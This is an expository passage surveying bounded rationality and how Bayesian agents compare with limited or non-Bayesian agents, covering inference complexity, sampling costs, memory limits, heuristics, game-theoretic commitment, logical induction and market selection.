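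### How hard is the Bayesian calculation?

Calculation takes real agents time and energy, and for some problems the amount is enormous. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, with a table for each one that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that feed into it. A network of 100 yes-or-no variables has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of values. The most direct way to find a posterior is to add up the probabilities of all the combinations that fit the observations.

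There are often shortcuts for exact inference in Bayesian networks, but probably none that always works. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard, because a network can represent any logical formula. We can toss a coin to make each of the formula's variables true or false, and add a final variable that is true if the whole formula is. The final variable has a probability above zero only if some assignment makes the formula true, and no known program can quickly determine, for every formula, whether such an assignment exists.

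In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even estimating a conditional probability to within a fixed margin of error is NP-hard. Randomised programs can't do it quickly for every network either, unless a widely believed conjecture is false. In 1997, however, they found a fast randomised method for networks in which no variable's probabilities change too drastically with the variables that feed into it. Huggins concludes that the difficulty comes from variables that are close to deterministic.

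In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij criticise psychologists who assume that people can always approximate Bayesian calculations efficiently. One common problem, finding the most probable combination of hypotheses given some evidence, is NP-hard, and so is finding a combination with nearly the highest probability. But the exact problem becomes tractable if the connections in the Bayesian network are sufficiently tree-like. Programs that approximate Bayesian inference quickly and well therefore do so only for some kinds of input, and Kwisthout and colleagues want researchers to identify which. These hardness results concern the worst case, so they don't show that the problems an agent ordinarily faces are hard.

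*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) shows that picking the best act can be as hard as computing the exact posterior, even though an agent might not need the exact posterior to do it. In a simple version of the argument, a machine tosses 1,000 coins and feeds the results into a long logical formula. A type A machine lights its lamp if the formula comes out true, and a type B machine lights its lamp if the formula comes out false. If the two types are equally likely at the start and the lamp lights, the posterior for type A is the share of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible results that make the formula true. The agent should guess A if this share is above one half, but deciding whether it is can be at least as hard as any problem in NP. Assuming that P differs from PP, a class that contains NP, Liu proves that no polynomial-time program can always pick the best act unless one act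 is best in every state.

In this example, the agent could simulate the lamp many times and estimate the share. It would guess wrong mainly when the share was close to one half, where a wrong guess would lose little. But simulation fails when the signal is very rare. For example, the lamp might light in a type A machine only if the coins satisfy one formula, and in a type B machine only if they satisfy another. If only one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible coin results satisfies the first formula and none satisfies the second, a lit lamp proves that the machine is type A, but the simulated lamp will almost certainly never light.

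Liu uses a construction of this kind to show that approximation doesn't help if the agent has to do well after every signal. If a right guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong guess earns 0.5, always guessing A guarantees at least 50% of the best possible expected reward after any signal. No deterministic polynomial-time program can guarantee 51% unless P equals NP. But sampling works if the number of possible signals is limited and the agent only needs to do well on average, with high probability.

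### Paying for each calculation

In 1971, I. J. Good gave the name "type II rationality" to maximising expected utility while accounting for the time and effort of deliberation. Ordinary, or "type I", rationality leaves these out.

Suppose an agent has to guess a machine's type and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer. One type has a posterior probability of 0.8, but the agent doesn't know which without calculating. Calculating the posterior exactly lowers its total reward by 0.10. The agent can instead draw one or more samples from the posterior and guess the type that appears most often. Each sample lowers its total reward by 0.01 and matches the more likely type with probability 0.8.

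With five samples, the majority matches the more likely type with probability 0.942. That type is the true one 80% of the time, so the agent is right with probability 0.942 × 0.8 + 0.058 × 0.2, or about 0.765. Subtracting 0.05 for the samples leaves an expected net reward of 0.715, compared with 0.70 for the exact calculation.

| Method | Accuracy | Average cost | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess blindly | 50% | 0 | 0.500 |
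| One sample | 68% | 0.01 | 0.670 |
| Majority of three samples | 73.8% | 0.03 | 0.708 |
| Majority of five samples | 76.5% | 0.05 | 0.715 |
| Majority of seven samples | 78.0% | 0.07 | 0.710 |
| Sample until one type leads by three | 79.1% | 0.048 | 0.742 |
| Exact calculation | 80% | 0.10 | 0.700 |

An agent that stops sampling as soon as one type is three ahead does better still, because it draws more samples only when the early ones are mixed. An ideal agent whose calculations carry no penalty gets 0.8, more than any of these.

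A limited agent can therefore beat one that always calculates the exact posterior when the same computation reduces both agents' reward equally. This refutes the advice to always calculate exactly, but not the advice to maximise expected utility, because an agent that included this reduction in its expected utility would choose to sample.

### How many samples are enough?

People often behave as if they decide from one or two samples. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which people predict quantities such as the total baking time of a cake that has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer is close to the Bayesian one, but individual answers vary about as much as the posterior, as if each person had drawn a few samples from it.

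Some psychologists took this as evidence that people aren't Bayesian, since statisticians usually draw hundreds or thousands of samples. Vul and colleagues reply that choosing between two options requires much less precision than estimating a probability. Suppose the agent faces many choices and every posterior probability between 0 and 1 is equally common. A blind guess is right 50% of the time, one sample raises this to 67%, three samples raise it to 70%, and an exact calculation raises it to 75%. The first sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement.

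They account for the time that sampling takes away from other decisions. Suppose someone has 100 seconds, needs one second to act on each decision and earns $1 for each right answer. Guessing blindly allows 100 decisions and earns $50 on average. If drawing one sample takes another second, there is time for only 50 decisions, so even perfect accuracy would earn no more than $50. If a wrong answer also loses $1, blind guessing earns nothing on average, and sampling becomes worthwhile. One sample per decision is then best unless acting takes at least about ten times as long as sampling.

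These results explain why an agent that already samples from a posterior might stop early, but they don't show that it should sample at all. Icard points out that Vul and colleagues compare different numbers of samples but don't compare sampling with other methods.

### Deciding how to decide

The agent in the machine example also had to work out that five samples were better than three or seven. If this took a further 0.05, the agent would net only 0.665, less than one that always draws one sample out of habit. The agent could first consider whether working it out was worthwhile, but that would also take effort, as would considering whether to consider it, and so on with no natural end.

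An agent can reduce the problem by reusing its conclusions. Drawing five samples instead of one gains 0.045 each time, so if the same decision comes up twice, the total gain already outweighs the effort of the extra sampling. An agent can also use a crude rule for deciding how long to think. Icard simulated agents on random Bayesian networks of five variables and random decisions with utilities between 0 and 100. Seven agents each drew a fixed number of samples. An eighth drew between one and 15, drawing more when the penalty per sample was lower. The best fixed numbers, two and three, averaged 67.4. The eighth agent averaged 68.5, even though Icard deducted the penalty for one extra sample each time it consulted its rule. But he wrote the rule himself, and the score doesn't include the effort of finding it.

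*R³-Bench* (2026) sets a related problem in which language models must divide a limited computing budget among several tasks. Models that solved a wide range of problems didn't necessarily divide the budget sensibly.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argue that we can end the regress only by judging an agent's whole program instead of its individual decisions. For a machine M and a set of environments with probabilities p(E), a bounded-optimal program is the program l with the highest value of

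Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E),

where V is the utility of what happens when M runs l in environment E. V includes anything lost because the program was too slow.

Russell and Subramanian use chess as an example. A program that searches every line of play to the end will pick the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time. At least one of the programs that fit in an eight-megabyte memory must have the best expected result in tournaments. A real machine can therefore meet the standard, although they don't claim to know which program does.

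Time pressure can make a less accurate method the best one. In one example, three procedures have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take two, five and seven seconds. If the agent knows it has at least seven seconds, it should run the slowest one. But suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds. The slowest procedure then finishes in time with probability 0.3, which gives an expected reward of 0.21, while the five-second procedure finishes in time with probability 0.5, which gives 0.25.

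A bounded-optimal program needn't contain a prior or calculate any probabilities. But p(E) is a prior held by whoever judges the programs, and the best program is the one that an ideal Bayesian designer with that prior would install. Bounded optimality keeps expected utility as the standard and applies it to programs instead of acts. The regress ends because the designer's computation isn't counted against the machine. Leaving it out seems reasonable for a program that will make millions of decisions, but less so for one that will make a single decision.

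In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) apply this standard to people. They work out which way of thinking would best use a person's limited time and mental capacity, then compare it with what people do. They argue that some apparent biases result from using limited resources well. This explanation needs independent evidence about those resources, because one could make almost any behaviour look optimal by assuming suitable limits, just as one could by choosing a prior after seeing the results. In *Resource Rationality*, Icard (2023) accepts that judgements about what is optimal depend on what is good for an agent and what it is able to do.

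### Should a limited agent still look Bayesian?

Sometimes the best limited agent doesn't resemble a Bayesian at all. In an example from Icard's 2014 paper, an agent estimates a quantity from one noisy measurement. Both the quantity and the measurement error follow bell curves. If the quantity has a mean of 10 and the two variances are equal, the best estimate is

5 + 0.5 × measurement.

An agent can learn the numbers 5 and 0.5 by trial and error, without representing the prior or the noise separately. In Icard's simulation, an agent that slowly learned its formula became indistinguishable from the Bayesian one after about 100,000 trials. It then needed only one multiplication and one addition per estimate, so it would have no reason to do the full Bayesian calculation.

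The separate representation becomes useful when the problem changes. If someone installs a better instrument whose error variance is a third of the quantity's variance, the best formula becomes 2.5 + 0.75 × measurement. A Bayesian agent that knows about the instrument can use this formula immediately, while the other agent has to learn it from new trials.

Icard found a similar pattern when agents had to predict a hidden feature of an object from earlier objects. A simple agent guessed at random when an observation was new and otherwise chose the feature it had seen most often. After three objects with three features each, it was right 56.1% of the time, compared with 60.8% for an approximate Bayesian agent that tracked ten possible groupings. After 30 objects, the simple agent was right 65.4% of the time and the Bayesian agent 66.2%, a difference that might not be worth the extra computation.

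According to Icard, approximately Bayesian agents have an advantage when they face many kinds of problems, have little data for some of them, or can apply what they learn from one problem to another. Even then, Bayesian calculation may not be worth the computation it takes. A later article, *Bayes, Bounds, and Rational Analysis* (2022), considers when approximately Bayesian agents would be rational if thinking carried a penalty modelled on thermodynamics.

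### Learning with a few memory states

Limited memory can require behaviour that looks even less Bayesian. Suppose an agent sees an endless series of signals from a single machine, each with an 80% chance of being right about the machine's type, and must be ready to name that type at any moment. An ideal agent keeps a count of the signals and becomes practically certain of the type. An agent with only S memory states can't keep a count that grows without limit.

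Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover worked out in 1970 how well such an agent can do. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives their formula for the lowest long-run error rate it can approach:

1 / (1 + √(γ^(S−1))).

Here γ is the largest likelihood ratio that a single observation can give in favor of one hypothesis, multiplied by the largest that one can give in favor of the other. In this example, an "A" signal is 4 times as likely from a type A machine and a "B" signal is 4 times as likely from a type B machine, so γ is 4 × 4 = 16. With four states, the lowest error rate is 1/65.

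The obvious method is a counter that moves up one state for each "A" signal and down one for each "B" signal, and stays put when it can't go further. The agent guesses A in the upper half of the states and B in the lower half. If the machine is type A, a four-state counter spends its time in the states, from lowest to highest, in the ratio 1 : 4 : 16 : 64. The agent wrongly guesses B in the two lowest states, so its error rate is 5/85, or 5.9%.

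Hellman and Cover made the counter less likely to leave its end states. In the top state, a "B" signal moves it down only with a small probability δ, and in the bottom state, an "A" signal moves it up with the same probability. The ratio becomes 1 : 4δ : 16δ : 64, so with a δ of 1% the error rate is about 1.6%. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) explains that the agent now spends more time in the end states, where its guesses are most reliable. A smaller δ brings the error rate closer to the limit, but the agent takes longer to reach that rate.

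| Memory states | Error of the ordinary counter | Lowest error with random moves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 1.5% | 0.1% |

This is consistent with the convexity argument that some deterministic policy does at least as well as any random one, because that policy may need more memory. Hellman and Cover showed in 1971 that, for any number of memory states, there are problems in which every deterministic agent with that many states does hardly better than guessing, while a two-state agent that moves between its states at random is almost always right.

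In 2014 the economist Andrea Wilson studied an agent with a memory of this kind that must eventually act at an unpredictable time. She showed that the best use of this memory produces several familiar biases. An agent in an end state ignores most evidence against its view, as people with confirmation bias do. First impressions matter too much, whereas an ideal agent's posterior wouldn't depend on the order of the signals. Two agents can also keep disagreeing after seeing the same evidence. If two agents with a δ of 1% start at opposite ends and both see ten "A" signals and ten "B" signals, there is about an 82% chance that neither leaves its end state.

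These biased agents earn more than others with the same amount of memory, but less than an ideal agent with unlimited memory. The biases are therefore the best response to limited memory.

### Can ignoring information improve accuracy?

Some psychologists make the bolder claim that ignoring information can improve judgements even when using it takes no extra time or effort. Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton defend this "less is more" effect in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009). They report comparisons on 20 real data sets, each containing several cues. In one, the task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, and the cues included the attendance rate.

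One simple method, take-the-best, checks the cues in order of past reliability and chooses the option favoured by the first cue that distinguishes the two. Another, tallying, counts the cues that favour each option, giving every cue equal weight. Multiple regression estimates a separate weight for each cue. The methods learned from half of each data set and made predictions for the other half.

| Method | Accuracy on the data it learned from | Accuracy on new data |
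|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 77% | 68% |
| Take-the-best | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 73% | 69% |

Regression did best on the data it had already seen and worst on new data. When samples are small, its weights partly fit chance patterns in them. The simple methods have fewer numbers to estimate, so they do this less. On average, take-the-best used only 2.4 of 7.7 cues.

The comparison is fair to regression, but ordinary regression represents Bayesian agents poorly because it corresponds to a flat prior over the weights. To see the difference a prior makes, suppose the true weights of many cues follow a bell curve with mean 0.6 and variance 0.01. Estimating each weight from a small sample gives an error variance of 0.04, and a sample 16 times as large reduces it to 0.0025. The table gives the average squared error of three ways of setting the weights.

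| Method | Small sample | Large sample |
|---|---|---|
| Use the measured weights | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| Give every cue a weight of 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Bayesian estimate with the correct prior | 0.008 | 0.002 |

With the small sample, ignoring the measurements works better than trusting them fully, but the Bayesian agent does better than both by moving a fifth of the way from 0.6 to the measured weight. With the large sample, it moves four fifths of the way.

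Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love made a similar argument for the real methods in 2018, proving that tallying and take-the-best give the same answers as Bayesian regression with an infinitely strong prior. For tallying, suppose the agent knows each cue's direction and has the same prior for the size of every weight, the half of a bell curve that falls from its peak at zero. As this curve gets narrower, the data have less influence, and all the estimated weights approach the same small positive number. Choosing the option with the higher total then amounts to counting cues.

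A range of Bayesian models with priors of moderate strength lies between this extreme and ordinary regression. In all of Parpart and her colleagues' simulations, some model in this range did better than either extreme. They conclude that simple methods succeed because their implicit priors roughly fit the environment, and that giving information less weight is better than discarding it.

This convincingly answers the claim that ignorance itself improves accuracy. It doesn't show that people should give up simple methods, because finding a prior of the right strength and running the regression takes effort. With the small sample, the Bayesian estimate's squared error was only 0.002 lower than that of equal weights, which may not justify that effort.

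### When others know about the limit

In games, an agent's limits can change what other players do. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. If they play only once, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

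Now suppose that two ideal agents play 100 rounds and both know when the game will end. In round 100 they have no later rounds to consider, so they both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect throughout and each finishes with 100 points.

Suppose instead that one player can only follow tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If the other player is an ideal agent that knows this, its best plan is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last. The ideal agent then gets 301 points and the limited player gets 297. An ideal agent in the limited player's place would have got only 100.

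Cooperation can also last when both players are limited but can choose their own programs. Suppose that each must use a program with at most 99 memory states, and that both choose tit for tat, which gives them 300 points each. Switching to another program helps only if it defects in the last round and in no other, because earlier defections lose more in retaliation than they gain. But a program needs 100 states to count to the last round, so neither player can improve on tit for tat. (Constant defection by both players is still an equilibrium too.)

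Abraham Neyman proved a much more general result in 1985. As Russell and Subramanian describe it, almost complete cooperation is possible in equilibrium if each player's number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Players can therefore have enough memory to count the rounds and still cooperate in most of them.

The limit helps here because it works as a commitment. An ideal agent that could visibly bind itself to tit for tat would also get 297 points against another ideal agent. If it can't, the limited player has an option that the ideal agent lacks. The ideal agent's disadvantage also depends on its opponent being sure that it is ideal. David Kreps and three other economists showed in 1982 that even a small chance that a player is following tit for tat can sustain cooperation for most of a long game.

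Being known to have information can also hurt a player. Suppose two players bet on whether the trillionth decimal digit of π is odd or even. The first player announces a guess, and then the second does. If they agree, both get 2. If they disagree, the one who is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing.

If neither player can calculate the digit, the second player does best by disagreeing, because an even chance of 6 is worth 3. Each player then expects 3. But if the first player is an ideal agent and the second knows it, the first will announce the right answer, the second will copy it, and both will get 2. If the first player could calculate the digit secretly, the second would still disagree and the first would get 6. The ideal agent therefore does worse because the other player knows it can calculate the digit. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, since it assumes that having the information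 doesn't change the payoffs an agent faces.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

An ideal agent must know every digit of π, because each digit follows from the definition of π and the probability axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1. An agent that considers a digit equally likely to be odd or even therefore has incoherent beliefs, even if calculating that digit would take it a century. Savage admitted in 1967 that the theory requires someone betting on a remote digit of π to calculate it, although doing so might cost more than the prize.

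A limited agent needs some way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that it hasn't worked out. Bayes' theorem can't provide them by itself, since a prior that obeys the axioms already contains all the answers. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and several colleagues proposed a method called logical induction, which treats probabilities as prices in an imaginary market:

1. Each day, the agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if the statement is true.
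2. A growing list of simple programs, called traders, buy and sell shares at these prices.
3. A separate process gradually proves theorems, which show what some of the shares are worth.
4. The agent simulates the traders, limits how much each can lose, and looks for prices at which their combined trades make almost no profit however the open questions turn out.

Such prices always exist if the amount each trader buys or sells changes smoothly with the price. The method guarantees that no polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

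Suppose, for example, the agent always charges 40 cents for a share in "this digit of π is even" when it can't yet calculate the digit. If half of these digits are even, a trader that buys every such share will average 10 cents of profit on each. Its profits would grow without limit, so the agent can't keep charging 40 cents forever. If no fast program can find a pattern in the digits, the price must approach 50 cents. The agent learns a sensible probability for digits it hasn't calculated.

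This relaxes the Dutch book standard, which requires protection from every possible bookmaker. A bookmaker who has spent a century calculating one digit can still take money from the agent. In the long run, the agent's prices approach probabilities that obey the usual axioms. The agent also often learns to expect a pattern in the theorems well before it can prove individual cases.

A logical inductor can't answer mathematical questions better than an ideal agent, which already knows all the answers. It is also impractical for a limited agent, because Garrabrant and his colleagues' algorithm would be far too slow to use and their guarantees don't limit how long the prices can stay badly wrong.

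## What happens when Bayesian and non-Bayesian learners compete?

In computer simulations published in 2013 and 2021, the philosopher Igor Douven compared Bayesian agents with agents that give extra credit to good explanations. Both kinds of agent try to learn how many of the ten balls in an urn are violet; the rest are green. They start by treating every number of violet balls from 0 to 10 as equally likely, then watch as the computer repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back.

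Douven calls the rival agents explanationists. Like a Bayesian, an explanationist multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability it gave to the latest ball. It then adds a fixed bonus to whichever hypothesis makes all the draws so far most likely, splitting the bonus if there is a tie, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. For hypothesis H,

new probability of H ∝ P(ball|H) × P(H) + H's bonus.

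If the first ball is violet, a Bayesian agent raises its probability that all ten are violet from 9% to 18%. An explanationist with a bonus of 0.1 raises it to 32%.

### Speed and accuracy

For each possible urn, Douven simulated 1,000 sequences of 500 draws and recorded when each agent first became more than 90% confident in the true hypothesis. For every urn, the draw at which this was most likely to happen came earlier for the explanationist than for the Bayesian. This was still true when he counted only cases where the agent stayed above 90% for the rest of the sequence.

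If all ten balls are violet, the explanationist is more than 90% confident of this after 8 draws and the Bayesian after 22. But if only nine are violet, the first 8 draws will all be violet 43% of the time, and the explanationist will then be more than 90% confident in the wrong hypothesis. The Bayesian would need 22 violet draws in a row to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is only 10%. If all eleven kinds of urn are equally common, an urn that has produced 8 violet balls in a row is all violet about 60% of the time. After those 8 draws, an explanationist would pay $80 for a ticket worth $100 if the urn is all violet, and lose about $20 on average.

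The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that some terrible rules do well on Douven's measure of speed. He imagines an agent that keeps its initial beliefs for the first nine draws, becomes certain after the tenth that the urn contains as many violet balls as it has seen, and never changes its mind after that. If this agent is ever right, it is right by the tenth draw. An agent that became certain of a random hypothesis after one draw would score even better.

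Douven also compared the agents' accuracy, using 1,000 sequences of 1,000 draws for each urn. He checked them at five points using the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between an agent's probabilities and the truth. For every urn and at every point, the explanationist was more likely to be the more accurate agent. But the Bayesian was more accurate on average, because its leads were usually large and the explanationist's were small.

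This average has to favour the Bayesian. Douven tested each urn equally often, which matches the agents' prior, and no other way of updating has a better expected Brier score under that prior. Similarly, P. M. Brown proved in 1976 that, whatever decisions an agent will face, conditionalization has at least as high an expected reward under the agent's prior as any other updating rule. So although the explanationist is faster and more often ahead, its expected reward under the prior is no higher than the Bayesian's. It can be higher in particular worlds, such as the one where all the balls are violet.

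Douven thinks an agent could reasonably care more about usually being ahead than about its average accuracy. Pettigrew answers with the example of a drug that is equally likely to help a patient slightly, to help a little more, or to cause terrible harm. The drug helps two times out of three, but that is a poor reason to prescribe it. Douven has also argued that the right balance between goals depends on the situation, and that an explanationist can adjust its bonus accordingly. This is convenient, but a Bayesian that gains from announcing results early can announce them before it is 90% confident.

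The accuracy comparison is fair in most respects, since both agents have the same prior and see the same draws. Douven added a game that is less fair. Both players must raise a hand whenever they are more than 90% confident in some hypothesis, and they score points for being right. Pettigrew points out that a Bayesian wouldn't choose to play this way. In a simplified version, where a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, a Bayesian would raise its hand whenever it was more than 50% confident. The game doesn't let the Bayesian choose the act with the highest expected utility, so a loss would be weak evidence against the theory.

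In 2017 Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers put the agents in groups. Each agent drew from its own urn, which had the same contents as the others, and after updating on its draws it averaged its probabilities with those of agents who held similar views. For most urn contents, groups using some explanationist rule ended up more accurate than any group that used Bayes' theorem for the draws. Pettigrew replies that averaging isn't Bayesian. Suppose two agents in the machine game both start at 50%, and each sees a different "A" signal, making both 80% confident in type A. Averaging leaves them at 80%, but a Bayesian would treat the other agent's confidence as evidence of a second signal and move to 94%. The experiment therefore compares two hybrid methods, and its Bayesian agents don't use all their information.

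### Why accurate traders get rich

Markets provide a more direct test, because traders who forecast badly lose money to those who forecast well. Milton Friedman and other economists argued in the 1950s that markets would therefore eliminate irrational traders. Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Lawrence Blume and David Easley in 2006, worked out when this happens. Their main result is that in complete markets, where traders can buy a claim on every possible event, wealth flows to those whose beliefs are nearest the truth in relative entropy. This holds if the traders are equally patient and the economy doesn't grow or shrink without limit.

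Suppose an event happens in 60% of rounds. One trader believes the probability is 0.6 and another believes it is 0.5. Both value money logarithmically, so each divides its money between the two possible results in proportion to its beliefs, as a Kelly gambler does. They start with $100 each. A claim that pays $1 if the event happens then costs 55 cents, halfway between their beliefs, and the opposite claim costs 45 cents. The first trader spends $60 on the event and $40 against it, and the second spends $50 on each. If the event happens, the first finishes with $109.09 and the second with $90.91. If it doesn't, they have $88.89 and $111.11.

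The ratio of their wealth is thus multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 when the event happens and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 when it doesn't. After 500 typical rounds, the first trader is richer by a factor of

1.2³⁰⁰ × 0.8²⁰⁰ ≈ 23,600.

It will be behind only a little more than 1% of the time. The price also approaches 60 cents, because the first trader eventually owns nearly everything.

A patient trader can end up richer than a more accurate one. If the accurate trader consumed 4% of its wealth each round and the other consumed 1%, the accurate trader would typically have about 1/200 of the other's wealth after 500 rounds. Muraviev (2011), in *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses*, largely confirmed the selection result for complete markets with more varied traders, but found that habits also affect who survives by changing how much risk traders are willing to take.

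The traders can buy the same claims at the same prices, and the first trader wins repeatedly. But it may be richer only because someone told it the true probability. It doesn't need Bayes' theorem, since a trader that always believed the probability was 0.6, whatever the evidence, would earn the same.

### Bayesian traders against no-regret traders

In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) study markets where Bayesian traders compete with "no-regret" traders, whose average growth rate approaches that of the best fixed way, in hindsight, of dividing their money. They prove that a trader survives, meaning its share of total wealth doesn't shrink to zero, only if its regret stays within a constant of every competitor's, so low regret alone isn't enough.

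The table compares a trader who knew the true probability with four others when the event happens in exactly 60% of rounds. It gives the ratio of that trader's wealth to each of theirs. The second trader estimates the probability as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after the event has happened k times in n rounds.

| Trader | After 500 rounds | After 5,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian who considers 50% and 60% | 2 | 2 |
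| Trader who follows the past frequency | 18 | 58 |
| Bayesian who considers 55% and 70% | 26 | 230 billion |
| Trader who always believes 50% | 23,600 | 5 × 10⁴³ |

The frequency trader's regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds, which is normally an excellent result. The average growth rate of its wealth catches up with the first Bayesian's, but its share of their combined wealth still shrinks towards zero. It does far better against the Bayesian whose list omits the truth. Easley and colleagues prove that such a Bayesian's share of wealth almost surely shrinks to zero in competition with any no-regret trader, however small the error in its list.

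The table compares priors, so neither result is a clean test of Bayesian theory. The frequency trader is also a Bayesian, with a prior that treats every frequency as equally likely. The first Bayesian wins because its prior contains more information, limiting the possibilities to two, one of which is right.

Easley and colleagues also show that if a Bayesian agent makes tiny random errors in weighing new data against its current beliefs, its beliefs never settle, even if the errors average zero. It therefore loses to any trader whose beliefs converge to the truth. The comparison is uneven because only the Bayesian makes calculation errors, but the result matters to anyone building a real trader.

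They suggest two repairs. The first is to keep every hypothesis's probability above a minimum, so that the trader can recover if the world changes. The second is to follow the Bayesian strategy while simulating a no-regret trader, and to switch if the simulated trader earns too much more. If the Bayesian's list includes the true hypothesis, the second method rarely switches and its expected regret stays bounded. Otherwise, its average regret still shrinks to zero.

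### Incomplete markets

When traders can't buy a claim on every event, they can't always bet on their disagreements. Wealth may then depend more on saving than on forecasting. Suppose everyone must hold the same single asset and nobody can bet on its returns. A cautious trader who wrongly expects low returns might save 97% of its wealth each round to protect its future, while an otherwise identical trader with accurate beliefs saves 95%. After 500 rounds, the mistaken trader is (97/95)⁵⁰⁰, or about 33,000, times richer.

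The accurate trader saved less because it valued spending and correctly judged that it could afford to spend more. The mistaken trader ends up wealthier, but by its own standards it would have been better off saving less. Its survival therefore doesn't count as a defeat for the Bayesian, which was maximising the value it got from spending, not its wealth.

Mistaken traders can also survive by affecting prices. A well-known model by J. Bradford De Long and colleagues showed that such traders can cause distortions that rational traders don't remove. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) attributes the survival of less rational traders to how the two types affect each other's returns and how their trading costs differ. If the more rational traders pay more to trade, a fair comparison has to separate the effect of those costs from the effect of their beliefs.

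### Learning less from each observation

The economist Filippo Massari argued in a 2020 working paper that under-reacting to evidence may be a sensible response to the risk that all of one's models are wrong. In a simple version, an agent calculates the Bayesian posterior after each observation but moves its beliefs only a tenth of the way towards it.

In the 60% coin example, suppose the agents consider only a 90% and a 40% chance of heads. A Bayesian becomes almost certain of 40%, while an under-reacting agent hovers around the best mixture, which gives the 90% hypothesis a weight of 0.4. From there, Bayesian updating would raise the weight to 0.6 after a head or lower it to 0.1 after a tail. The under-reacting agent moves only part of the way, to 0.42 or 0.37. In ten typical flips, the six heads raise the weight about as much as the four tails lower it, so it tends to stay near 0.4.

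In a complete market with log-utility traders, the under-reacting agent would typically be more than a trillion times as rich as the Bayesian after 500 rounds. It also risks relatively little. If both agents start from even odds, the Bayesian can never become more than 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as rich as the under-reacting agent, whatever the coin does. This is because each small step raises the logarithm of a hypothesis's weight by at least a tenth of what a full step would, and no weight can more than double from its starting value. The under-reacting agent therefore survives even when one of the two hypotheses is true.

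This is among the fairest wins for a non-Bayesian rule. The agents have the same prior, evidence and bets, and the winner doesn't need to know the true frequency. But it doesn't beat every reasonable Bayesian, since one that considered all frequencies would also learn to forecast 60%. Under-reaction is more useful when the truth is too complicated to put on any list of hypotheses, but it helps only if some mixture of the listed hypotheses forecasts well.

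Accurate forecasts may not be enough, because the hypothesis that fits best can recommend the wrong act. In *Learning and equilibrium in misspecified models*, Massari and Newton argue that when this happens, agents with other learning rules can invade a population of Bayesians. Their later paper, *Rational beliefs when the truth is not an option* (2022), proposes a goal that accounts for both fit and payoff, and an algorithm for pursuing it.

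### When do mistaken models spread?

Other economists still assume that agents update by Bayes' theorem, and ask which sets of hypotheses, or models, would survive if agents with higher rewards became more common. In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) study agents who face a decision alone and learn from the previous generation's results. Occasionally a few agents adopt a broader model, and they become more common if it leads them to better acts.

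A broader model can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose everyone believes the 60% coin lands heads 90% of the time, and so bets on heads. A few agents then start to consider 40% as well. Because 40% fits the data better than 90%, they switch to tails, win less often and die out. The belief in 90% survives because the broader model still leaves out the true frequency. Agents who considered 60% would bet on heads and do no worse than anyone else.

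A mistaken belief can be even harder to displace if it concerns actions that nobody takes. Fudenberg and Lanzani show that no new model can displace beliefs that fit all the results people see, even if those beliefs are wrong about the actions people don't take. The Bayesian agent that abandons a good arm in the bandit problem is in a similar position. A mistaken model doesn't beat a correct one under equal conditions in either case. These results count against the assumption that an agent always earns more by considering more hypotheses.

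When agents interact, one with a mistaken model can earn more than one with a correct model. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (He and Libgober, 2025) illustrates this with two firms that sell the same product and each choose how much to make. To put numbers on the example, suppose the profit per unit is 12 minus the total number of units made. Two firms that understand this each make 4 units and earn 16.

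Suppose one firm believes that each extra unit lowers the price by only half as much as it really does. It fits the rest of its model to the prices it sees, and ends up making 6 units. A correct rival that knows this does best to make only 3. The mistaken firm earns 18 and the correct one earns 9. The mistake commits the firm to high output, much as limited memory can commit a player to tit for tat.

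If every firm made this mistake, each would produce 4.8 units and earn only 11.52. But a single correct firm entering that market would earn less, 10.24, because its mistaken rivals would produce 5.6 units when competing with it. The mistake could therefore persist even though it leaves every firm poorer.

The comparison fails one condition of a fair test, because a firm's reward depends on what its rival knows about how it thinks. A firm with the correct model would also earn 18 if it could visibly commit to making 6 units. He and Libgober note that the advantage can disappear if firms can't tell which type they are facing. It always disappears when each agent's reward depends only on its own actions, because no agent can then earn more than one with the correct model.

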